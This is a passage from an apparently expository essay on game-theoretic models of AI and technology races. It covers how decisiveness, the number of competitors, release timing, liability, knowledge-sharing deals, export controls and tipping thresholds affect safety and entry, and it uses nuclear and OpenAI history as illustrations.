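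Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck plays a part, so the higher score no longer always wins. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning rises with its lead in performance. The formula is the one Roussel and colleagues use, and the "decisiveness" of the race, m (1/σ in their notation), sets how fast the chance rises. At m = 0 each state has a 50% chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 88% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

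When luck helps decide who wins, the strange result for level rivals disappears. If two states know they are exactly level, each gains by cutting safety until the extra chance of winning is worth no more than the extra danger. They stop at a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), or at 1 if that is smaller. With enmity at 0.9, the states choose 0.22 at m = 10 and 0.44 at m = 5. At m = 2 they take every precaution, since cutting corners would hardly affect who wins.

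Whether openness or secrecy is safer also depends on how decisive the race is. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. In a very decisive race, the corner-cutting can outweigh the relaxation, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive one, even close rivals have little reason to cut corners, so openness is safer. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the switch comes at m = 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. The two papers therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest, and in both, risk is lowest when states know nothing at all about capabilities.

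Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race tends to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still feared that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Beliefs matter as much as facts here, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against hype about fast and certain progress.

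They also give four historical illustrations:

- In the missile race of the 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of a large lead without proving it. The US Air Force believed them and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
- The space race had a small gap that everyone could see after the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the United States hurried to catch up.
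- South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race because they did not know that they were behind.
- Most states without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are, and have agreed not to build any.

All four cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. The missile race is an especially weak example because it was mostly a contest to build more of an existing weapon, and the danger was war rather than a laboratory accident. Still, it shows that a false belief about a rival's lead can drive an arms build-up.

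Both models also take the rivals' hostility as given. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when states are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A distant laggard matters less in those cases, which fits the d/e rule.

### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

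In the table above, going from two teams to five raises the danger in most cases. When teams know everything, the danger rises because the average gap between first and second shrinks as teams are added. The gap is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so it is half as large with five teams as with two. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high. Extra teams then make it less likely that the best team is weak, and the danger falls slightly, from about 4.7% to 4.0%.

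*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which each firm divides its money and computing power between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. An earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), describes the rest of the set-up. Firms finish at random times, and the chance of catastrophe depends on how much the first firm to finish spent on speed relative to safety. A catastrophe badly harms every firm. If there is no catastrophe, the winner takes a prize.

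If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole spends more on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Adding rivals has two opposing effects on each firm. It weakens the firm's reason to hurry, because extra speed is less likely to make it the winner. But it also weakens the firm's reason to be careful, because its own corner-cutting affects the outcome only if it wins. In a field of ten equal firms, another firm wins nine times out of ten, and the outcome then depends on that firm's safety level.

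Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical number of firms, AGI becomes so dangerous that it is no longer worth having, even for the winner, but firms race anyway. In the earlier example, with a prize worth 100 and a disaster worth −500, winning is worth 40 when the chance of disaster is 10%, but 80 − 100 = −20 when it is 20%. The break-even chance is one in six. At 20%, a firm still prefers winning because it can expect −100 if a rival with an equally dangerous system gets there first. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

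This is close to the "suicide region" that Tan found for two players. Tan also mentions the economists Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing that risk. If they are right, fear of a catastrophe could weaken efforts to prevent one even without a competitor.

The critical size also matters for policy, because giving each firm more resources makes AGI's arrival safer in markets below that size and more dangerous in markets above it. The extra resources bring AGI sooner in either case. A plausible reason for the difference is that firms in a small market want AGI soon because it is worth having. With plenty of resources they will get it soon anyway, so they can put more into safety. In a large market, firms expect AGI to be bad, so they have some reason to delay it, and extra resources make delay harder.

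A limit on computing power therefore works better in a crowded market than in a concentrated one. In a concentrated market, it would still delay AGI, but the firms might take more risk with the computing power they had left. Reducing the number of competitors lowers the danger more directly, and Dziuda suggests combining it with support for the firms that remain. The drawback is less competition over price and quality. A government also can't merge foreign companies with its own, so consolidation at home may do little about an international race.

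Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that two other policies can help in some circumstances. If a firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals have less reason to hurry, and all the firms can end up better off. A cautious public project can also help by giving society a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care. The earlier version of the model also covers a cap on speed, which makes sense because every firm in it goes faster than is best for society. If the players are countries, they go faster still to keep a rival from winning.

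These results help explain why an executive might ask for regulation while spending billions on a race. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm can support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because they relieve it of pressure to keep up. A particular executive may still be insincere, since a firm could also ask for rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists behind that model, had earlier found almost the opposite effect of numbers. In the game that Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses, every player ends up with a technology to use, and the players choose how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make it stronger. But there is an unknown level of looseness beyond which it destroys everyone, and the loosest player sets the risk for all. If nothing goes wrong, each player's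 chance of the prize is

x^α / (the sum of x^α over all players),

where x is the player's looseness and α measures how much an advantage in strength counts.

A player that is stricter than another can loosen its restrictions to match the loosest player, which raises its chance of winning without changing the risk to everyone. It has no reason to stay stricter, so in any equilibrium without randomising, all players have exactly the same restrictions, even if some care much less about winning than others. Only the player that values the prize most determines which levels of restriction can last, because it is the first to be tempted to loosen further. Persuading the others to be more cautious has no effect unless that player changes too.

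Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness. Take a prize that is worth a tenth as much as a catastrophe is bad. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then:

| Players | If strength counts moderately (α = 3) | If strength counts heavily (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

With two players and α = 30, each accepts a 42% chance of catastrophe for the sake of at best an even chance of a much smaller prize. Both would be far better off with complete safety. Two is also the worst number of competitors. With more players, a little extra looseness is less likely to win the prize, while the player who loosens still bears the whole risk of dying. (This holds as long as the prize is no greater than the loss from catastrophe.)

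A competitor's incentive to be careful depends partly on what happens to the losers' systems. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the first AGI determines the whole outcome, so a firm's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins. In Polborn's model, a careless player endangers itself whether it wins or loses, and adding rivals doesn't reduce that danger. The first assumption suits a race to a superintelligence that nobody could catch up with, while the second looks more like the present market, in which several companies' models are in use at once.

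Polborn's optimism about larger numbers of players needs some caution, because all players in the model face the same hidden threshold, so ten equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one. If each system could fail in its own way, there would be ten chances of disaster, and adding players could raise the total risk even as each became stricter. The figures in the table also assume that players find the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because once one player drops all restrictions, the others gain nothing by keeping theirs. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in thinking that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, but as in a stag hunt, rivals who don't trust each other may not. Polborn notes that only the best equilibrium survives if the players move one after another instead of all at once.

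Emery-Xu and colleagues add a case between these two, in which the loser's tests also contribute to the danger and overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' choices. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If the two contribute equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows either side's capabilities, safety falls to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's choice counted. Under Polborn's rule, by contrast, the most reckless player sets the whole risk and faces all of it.

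The American atomic bomb project had to consider how much to risk for a prize. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any chance of ending humanity. Compton later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Polborn dismisses that precision as fantasy, since the real danger was that the physicists were using the wrong model. One early hydrogen bomb, for example, was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because its designers had ignored a reaction in part of the fuel. A developer who sets a strict limit on risk may still exceed it if the estimate is wrong.

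### When firms release too early

Companies also compete over when to release a system they have already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. A system is unsafe with a known probability. Testing may reveal a fault. Releasing the system reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it if it is not. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

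When testing is perfect, a firm learns nothing from an early release that it couldn't learn in private, so this case shows the effect of competition most clearly. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm alone in the market, and an unsafe one costs its owner 3 in liability. An early release has an expected immediate payoff of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so two firms acting together would both wait. The table gives each firm's total payoff over both periods, using the letters from the earlier games, with "racing" meaning early release. Correlation measures how strongly the two systems tend to be safe or unsafe together.

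| First mover's share | Correlation | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 | Both wait |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | Stag hunt |
| 80% | 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.14 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A small advantage for the first mover does no harm. A larger one creates a stag hunt, in which each firm holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. Choi and colleagues call early release in this situation a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. Correlation between the systems makes the race worse. If one system is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too, so the firms are more likely to compete in the market later, which is when an early start helps. When the systems are perfectly correlated, each firm releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues think AI systems are becoming more correlated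 because developers build so many of them on a few similar models.

Competition can also make firms too slow, even in a model with a first-mover advantage. If tests miss many faults and the firms' systems are alike, a firm can let its rival release first and learn from what happens. Both may then hold back when they would be better off, taken together, releasing and finding out. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms in the model go from releasing too early to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that neither wants to release early in any case.

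Liability can correct some of this. If the cost of an unsafe system in the example rises from 3 to 4, both firms wait even in the last row of the table. Unlike a shared disaster, a fine falls only on the firm that caused the harm, so it doesn't cancel out when a firm compares winning with losing. Liability has the same effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, making the team that causes a disaster pay 0.5, or half the value of a successful AI, raises the leader's safety limit from 0.4 to 0.8.

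But liability can be too high. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it did, while its customers enjoyed much of the benefit, would be too cautious. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm should pay D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm to society and C is what consumers gain for each unit of profit. If consumers gain 3 for each 1 the firm earns, it should pay for a quarter of the harm. With two firms, this rule aligns their joint interest with society's, but each may still want to release early to take customers from the other.

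A fine also deters only firms that expect to survive to pay it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes frontier developers as racing hard for market share, with leaders who talk about AGI in existential terms. A company that expects to fail if it comes second has little to lose from a judgment that would bankrupt it. A severe enough disaster may also leave no courts to order payment. Assuming that firms can withdraw an unsafe system also excludes the worst cases, such as a system its developer can no longer switch off.

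Choi and colleagues would therefore also reduce the advantage of going first and make systems less alike. They doubt that governments have good tools for either, particularly when firms release early for fear of missing out. Without such tools, they see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. These rules can stop a dangerous release without relying on the firm to fear a later penalty, but the regulator has to judge the danger from tests that may miss it.

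## When a rival's lead brings a laggard into the race

Nearly all the competitors in the last section had already joined the race and only had to decide how careful to be. This section is about actors still deciding whether to join. Economists first studied that decision in patent races, and their early models predict that a rival's lead will deter outsiders from joining.

### Why a lead usually discourages

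Suppose two firms want the same patent. Research costs each a fixed amount per month, and a firm's chance of making the discovery in any month rises with its experience. One firm researching alone could expect a profit, but if both kept going until one succeeded, each could expect a loss. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) proved that if one firm starts earlier, the other drops out immediately, however short the head start.

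The proof works backwards from a later point in the race. A firm that has researched for long enough has such a good chance of success that it will carry on whatever its rival does. The firm with the head start reaches that point first, while the other would still expect a loss from continuing and so would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one has no reason to spend anything on the race. It stays out even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the favourite.

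Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In their model, though, who wins depends on the players' efficiency, patience and how much they value the prize, as well as their distance from the finish, so a laggard that values the prize enough can sometimes win.

A small lead no longer decides the race if the laggard can leapfrog, or move ahead of the leader in accumulated progress. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. If research comes in stages, a firm with less experience may get lucky, finish the preliminary stage first and become the favourite. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a laggard can catch up before the leader reacts.

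Here is an example of the delay, using their rules. The patent is worth 100. In each round, a firm can advance one step at a cost of 5 or two steps at a cost of 20, without seeing its rival's choice. If both finish in the same round, the one that went further wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. Suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader advances only one step, the follower can tie by sprinting two. In equilibrium, the follower gives up 70% of the time and sprints 30% of the time, while the leader sprints 60% of the time to guard against a tie. A follower with three steps left can't even tie, so it always gives up.

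AI developers can probably leapfrog each other in both ways, since progress depends partly on lucky ideas and companies keep unreleased models private. A narrow lead is therefore a weak deterrent, though a wide one should still discourage rivals. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which luck plays a part, and finds that the leader still tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. By this reasoning, a leader who pulled far ahead would need less effort and be more likely to win.

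### What losing costs

The loser of these patent races only misses the prize. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies what happens when the loser also suffers further harm. It opens with the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the old missiles but feared who else might get them. In 1994, the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling nuclear weapons, and observers believed that Russia had cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

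Jehiel and colleagues show how a seller could make the most money from such fears. The seller warns each buyer that if it refuses to take part, the object will go to the rival it fears most. A buyer will then pay up to its own value for the object plus the worst harm it could suffer if a rival owned it. If two states each value a weapon at 10 and would each suffer 30 if the other had it, the seller could sell it to one of them for 40. But it would make more by keeping the weapon and charging each state 30 for the assurance that the other won't get it, for a total of 60.

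Each state in this example would pay four times what the weapon is worth to it. A laggard in an AI race may have a similar motive, but it can't buy the same assurance. By entering, it only makes its rival somewhat less likely to win. Entry is therefore worthwhile if

pV + qL > c,

where V and L are again the prize and the cost of losing, p is the laggard's chance of winning, q is the cut in the rival's chance of winning, and c is the cost of entry. Suppose that V = 100, c = 20 and p = 0.1. If losing costs nothing (L = 0), entry brings an expected 10 for a price of 20, so the laggard stays out. If L = 100 and q = 0.15, entry brings 10 + 15 = 25, so the laggard enters, though it still expects to lose nine times out of ten.

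In this example q is larger than p, which is possible if entering can stop the rival from winning without making the entrant win, for instance because both sides finish with comparable systems and neither can dominate the other. If there are only two players and one always wins outright, q equals p, and the laggard in the example would be indifferent between entering and staying out. In a crowded race q may be smaller than p, because some of the entrant's chance of winning is taken from competitors it didn't mind losing to. If q were 0.05, the laggard would enter only if L were above 200.

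The condition also helps to explain why a lead can both provoke and deter. Entry can't cut a rival's chance of winning by more than that chance was to begin with, so the laggard has more to prevent as the rival progresses, but at some point entry comes too late to prevent much. If a rival has only just begun and would win 10% of the time unopposed, q is only 0.05 even if entry halves that chance. Once the rival would win 50% of the time, entry that lowers its chance to 35% gives q = 0.15. When the rival is 95% sure to win, entry may lower its chance only to about 90%, and q is back to about 0.05. With L at 100 and p no higher than 0.1 in all three cases, the laggard enters only in the middle one.

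### Following costs less than leading

A leader may also improve the laggard's prospects by showing that the technology is possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests that innovations may encourage racing in this way, though it leaves the effect out of its model. Suppose a laggard thinks there is a 20% chance that some kind of AI is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance of getting there first. Then its chance of winning, p, is 0.1, and a prize of 100 doesn't justify a cost of 20. Now the leader demonstrates a working prototype. The laggard knows the technology is possible, but its chance of getting there first falls to 30% because it is behind. Even so, p has tripled to 0.3, and entry is worth 30 before counting any cost of losing.

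In the two-stage race that Fudenberg and colleagues describe, news of a rival's success can drive the other firm out instead of drawing it in. Both firms know from the start that the patent is achievable, so the other firm learns only that it is behind. An early demonstration of a surprising technology should therefore attract more entrants than another advance in a technology that everyone already believes is achievable.

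The leader's work may also make entry cheaper, because later developers can copy what worked and skip what didn't. The best current evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time since the best publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind when they came out, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

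Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. The real gap may be even larger, because labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes.

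Still, followers seem to stay within a year of the frontier on all of these measures. That lag is only indirect evidence of what keeping up costs, because a follower might be copying cheaply or spending heavily on its own research. An entrant can download a rival's weights and get a working system for almost nothing, but it won't learn how to build the next one by doing so. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

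These followers also remain in the race, although under the patent-race theory a firm that never expects to become the favourite should drop out. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". Their developers probably stay because a follower can earn something without winning. Mozilla found the best open model only three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price, and many customers will accept that trade-off. Those earnings add to the left side of the entry condition, so a rival's lead discourages followers less.

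Easy imitation could also be a reason to wait, since an actor that can catch up in four months at any time has no need to start today. Waiting is safe as long as nothing decisive happens within those four months. An actor that fears a leader could turn a short lead into permanent dominance needs to be close behind before that happens.

### The danger an entrant adds

The entry condition leaves out shared disaster. If entry raises the chance of disaster by r, and a disaster costs the entrant D, the condition becomes

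pV + qL − rD > c.

In the example, the laggard came out ahead by 5. If D is 500, one extra percentage point of danger cancels that gain. So an actor that worries about losing but much more about disaster should often stay out, even if it will then probably lose.

Others would want the laggard to stay out at a lower added risk of disaster than would deter the laggard itself. Suppose its entry raises the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, and ten actors, including the laggard, would each lose 500 in a disaster. The laggard counts only its own expected loss of 2.5, so it still expects a net gain of 2.5 from entering. The other nine have a combined expected loss of 22.5.

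An entrant may believe that r is negative because it would be more careful than the leader. Suppose the leader would be certain to win if unopposed, and would then have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The entrant would take a tenth of the leader's chances of winning, and its own risk of disaster if it won would be only 5%. If the leader carries on as before, the total risk falls from 20% to 18.5%. But a leader with a new competitor might cut corners, for the reasons given in the last section. If that raises the leader's own risk to 25%, the total becomes 23%, which is higher than if the entrant had stayed out. The entrant therefore has to be right about how the leader will react as well as how careful it would be itself, and the leader's reaction is harder to judge.

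### Gambling from behind

Stafford and colleagues ask what a laggard does once it is in a race and can use a technology it doesn't yet understand. In their model, two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. Each then decides whether to use the technology now or wait. If it goes ahead, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe and reliable, so a patient state can hope to win without danger. If both states try in the same period, the one with the more powerful version gets the first attempt.

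A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e, for enmity, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Here e is always below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

A simplified case shows what tempts the laggard. Suppose the leader will certainly win next period, so the laggard has one chance left. If it does nothing, it loses e. If it uses its best technology, one of three things happens:

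- it causes a disaster, with probability δ, and loses 1
- the attempt fails harmlessly, and it loses e as before
- it wins and loses nothing

Write k for the chance that the attempt settles the race one way or the other, by victory or disaster. The laggard's expected loss is then δ + (1 − k)e, so it gambles if

k × e > δ.

With enmity at 0.3 and k at 0.5, the laggard gambles if the chance of disaster is below 15%. If enmity rises to 0.6, it gambles at any risk below 30%. For a weak laggard whose attempt would settle the race only a fifth of the time (k = 0.2), the limits at those two levels of enmity are 6% and 12%. Greater hostility can therefore make up for lower capability, and the reverse, up to a point, but a laggard with almost no capability won't gamble however much it hates its rival.

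The full game is more complicated because the leader might fail or the laggard might catch up, but Stafford and colleagues find that the same product, k × e, determines how the states behave over a range of conditions. When the product is very low, nobody uses the technology until it is safe. When it is moderate, the laggard waits, and the race gets more dangerous if the laggard catches up, since both states then use a version they only partly trust. When the product is high, the laggard gambles while it is behind but becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

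So a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' rule that a longer lead lets the leader take more care. The models differ because in Stafford and colleagues' game, greater knowledge increases safety and a laggard may still act before the race is over. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter. In both models, the leader may also take more risk to finish ahead of a less careful rival.

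Modest safety improvements can backfire here too. One of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, has an equilibrium in which the laggard waits as long as the most powerful version carries at least about a 17% chance of disaster. Below that, the laggard always goes ahead, so research that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would lead to more attempts.

Stafford and colleagues assume that neither state faces the cost c of staying in the race, so they explain only how recklessly the laggard behaves once it is in. To make such a race safer, outsiders could in theory help the laggard catch up or help the leader get out of reach. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both and would rather reduce the hostility between the two states. That seems sensible, since outsiders can hardly know which side of the threshold a real laggard is on, and reducing hostility never increases the danger in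 the model.

### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out

A leader can also make staying out more attractive for a laggard. Stafford and Trager study an arrangement in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up its own research. They call this the IAEA solution, after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they aren't building bombs.

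In the model, research costs money, produces discoveries at random, and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Ordinary discoveries bring steady benefits. One discovery, and nobody knows in advance which, will eventually turn out to be "transformative AI", which gives its owner a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other state. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to whatever they would have done without it, which usually means a race.

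The leader gains because it is now certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gives up the chance to be first in return for a continuing supply of free, useful technology. Both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused, since the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a deal depends on the gap between them. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will give up with or without a deal. If they are worth more, it may keep researching however far behind it is. The leader then has little reason to share with a distant laggard that will probably never catch up, while a very close laggard would rather try to win. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal, and a leader three or more ahead refuses to share. Both agree only when the gap is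 two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Higher stakes can make a deal possible. In that example, losing the race to transformative AI lowers the loser's payoff by 4 per period. If it lowers the payoff by only 1, the laggard is willing to make a deal at any gap, but the leader never is, because it has too little to fear from a race. The harm from losing gives the leader a reason to make a deal here, whereas in the entry condition it gave the laggard a reason to race.

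A single cash payment won't keep the laggard from racing, because it can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail. While the laggard collects them, the leader keeps making discoveries, until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard will want to start racing just before that point, so the leader will want to stop paying a little earlier, and so on back to the first payment. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race if the leader cheats. Cash works in some cases where sharing doesn't, but it tends to fail when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off.

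Stafford and Trager also consider whether the deal holds when one side can't see what the other is doing. A laggard doing research in secret would have to pay for it and couldn't openly use the results, and an accident would expose it. The deal already gives the laggard most of the benefits for free. If transformative AI is probably many periods away, or accidents are likely or very harmful, cheating isn't worthwhile and the deal holds without inspections. If instead the leader could hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share one piece of knowledge every set number of periods. But if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, the deal collapses even though nobody cheated.

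These results are encouraging, but each version hides information from only one side. The results also depend on transformative AI being far away. A laggard that thinks the decisive discovery may come this year has much more to gain from a secret project, and many people in AI companies now talk as if that is possible.

The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that would only have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several of the objectors could have built a bomb within a decade. The final text promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, although around 40 could develop them.

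This fits the theory reasonably well, since the superpowers made concessions to countries that were close enough to worry them. But the treaty came with inspections, so it doesn't show that sharing works without verification. Some countries also stayed out because an ally's nuclear weapons protected them, which lowers L in the entry condition. The help may also have done harm. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, although one also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

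### Export controls

Export controls are the opposite of sharing. In 2022, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China and barred companies from building the most advanced chip factories there if they took certain American subsidies. Stafford and Trager count merely refraining from such controls as a form of sharing.

Controls make the entry condition harder to meet by raising c and lowering p and q. In the example where entry was worth 25, raising its cost from 20 to 30 keeps the laggard out. But controls may also persuade the laggard that the leader means it harm. If L rises from 100 to 150 as a result, entry is worth 32.5 and the laggard enters. Under a sharing deal, the laggard holds back partly because it would lose access to the leader's technology if it raced. Controls that have already cut off this access remove that threat, so the laggard has less reason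 to hold back.

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is a warning that withholding a technology may not keep a country out of a race. British scientists had worked on the wartime American project, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with allies like Britain. Within months, Britain decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952. It might have done so anyway, for status and independence, but the law didn't prevent it.

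China has invested heavily in making its own chips. Four years after the 2022 controls, a Chinese developer has the best open-weight model in the world, three months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. The controls haven't kept Chinese companies out of the race, but they may have slowed them, since nobody knows how close those companies would be with unlimited access to American chips. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, the worst result would be a China far enough behind to feel desperate but still capable enough to gamble.

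### Two entrants who feared losing

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The American programme started small and became enormous after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. At that stage the United States met nearly all of the condition for entry: the prize was large, confidence that a bomb could be built was growing, and losing to Hitler would have done almost unlimited harm.

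The German lead was imaginary. By 1942, the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German work continued on a small scale. A laggard decides whether to enter a race based on what it believes about the leader, and secrecy made this mistaken belief hard to correct. In late 1944, American investigators finally found good evidence that Germany had no bomb.

By then, fear of a German bomb had already started the American project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its bomb in July. The entry condition explains why the project didn't stop. Suppose that 15 of the 20 units of cost have already been spent. With L at zero, the prize is still worth an expected 10, and finishing costs only 5 more. The United States was also still at war with Japan, and many officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat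 was a rare exception who left when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. A project started out of fear of a rival can continue after the fear is gone, so reassuring a laggard works much better before it enters the race.

OpenAI began with a similar fear about a company, Google. In 2014, Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory trying to build AGI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly coming, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". That December, they and several colleagues announced OpenAI as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion. The following year, Musk wrote to his co-founders that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

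These emails are fairly good evidence that L mattered, but Altman had a reason to stress the threat, because he was trying to recruit Musk, who was already worried about DeepMind. The founders may also have wanted the prize for its own sake, if not for the money. Their original plan did fit the idea that q can be larger than p, because they intended to publish much of their work, which could have weakened Google's position even if OpenAI never won anything.

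They also hoped to be safer than the developer they feared, which amounts to betting that r is negative. Google's reaction complicates that bet. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about three months Google had announced Bard, a rival chatbot it had previously been in no hurry to offer the public.

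## How one entrant can bring in the rest

Google launched Bard in response to one rival. A race spreads further if that response gives another company a reason to enter, and that company's entry gives the next one a reason too. Social scientists call this tipping, and they developed much of the theory by studying crowds, neighbourhoods and ice hockey.

### Thresholds

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person in a crowd a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. At the threshold, the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with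 a threshold of 1, the window still gets broken, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. The two crowds are almost identical, though a newspaper would probably attribute the riot to a mob of radicals and the broken window to a lone troublemaker.

Suppose six AI developers, A to F, have thresholds of 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. A races whatever the others do, and B joins because A is racing. C and D will each join only if at least three others are racing, so the number of racers stays at two. Then C finds a new investor, and its threshold falls from 3 to 2. C enters, which makes three racers and brings in D. D's entry brings in E, and E's brings in F.

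A tipping point is the number of participants beyond which each new entrant makes it worthwhile for another to follow. With the original thresholds, the tipping point was three. If a government had paid F to enter as the third racer, C, D and E would have followed without payment.

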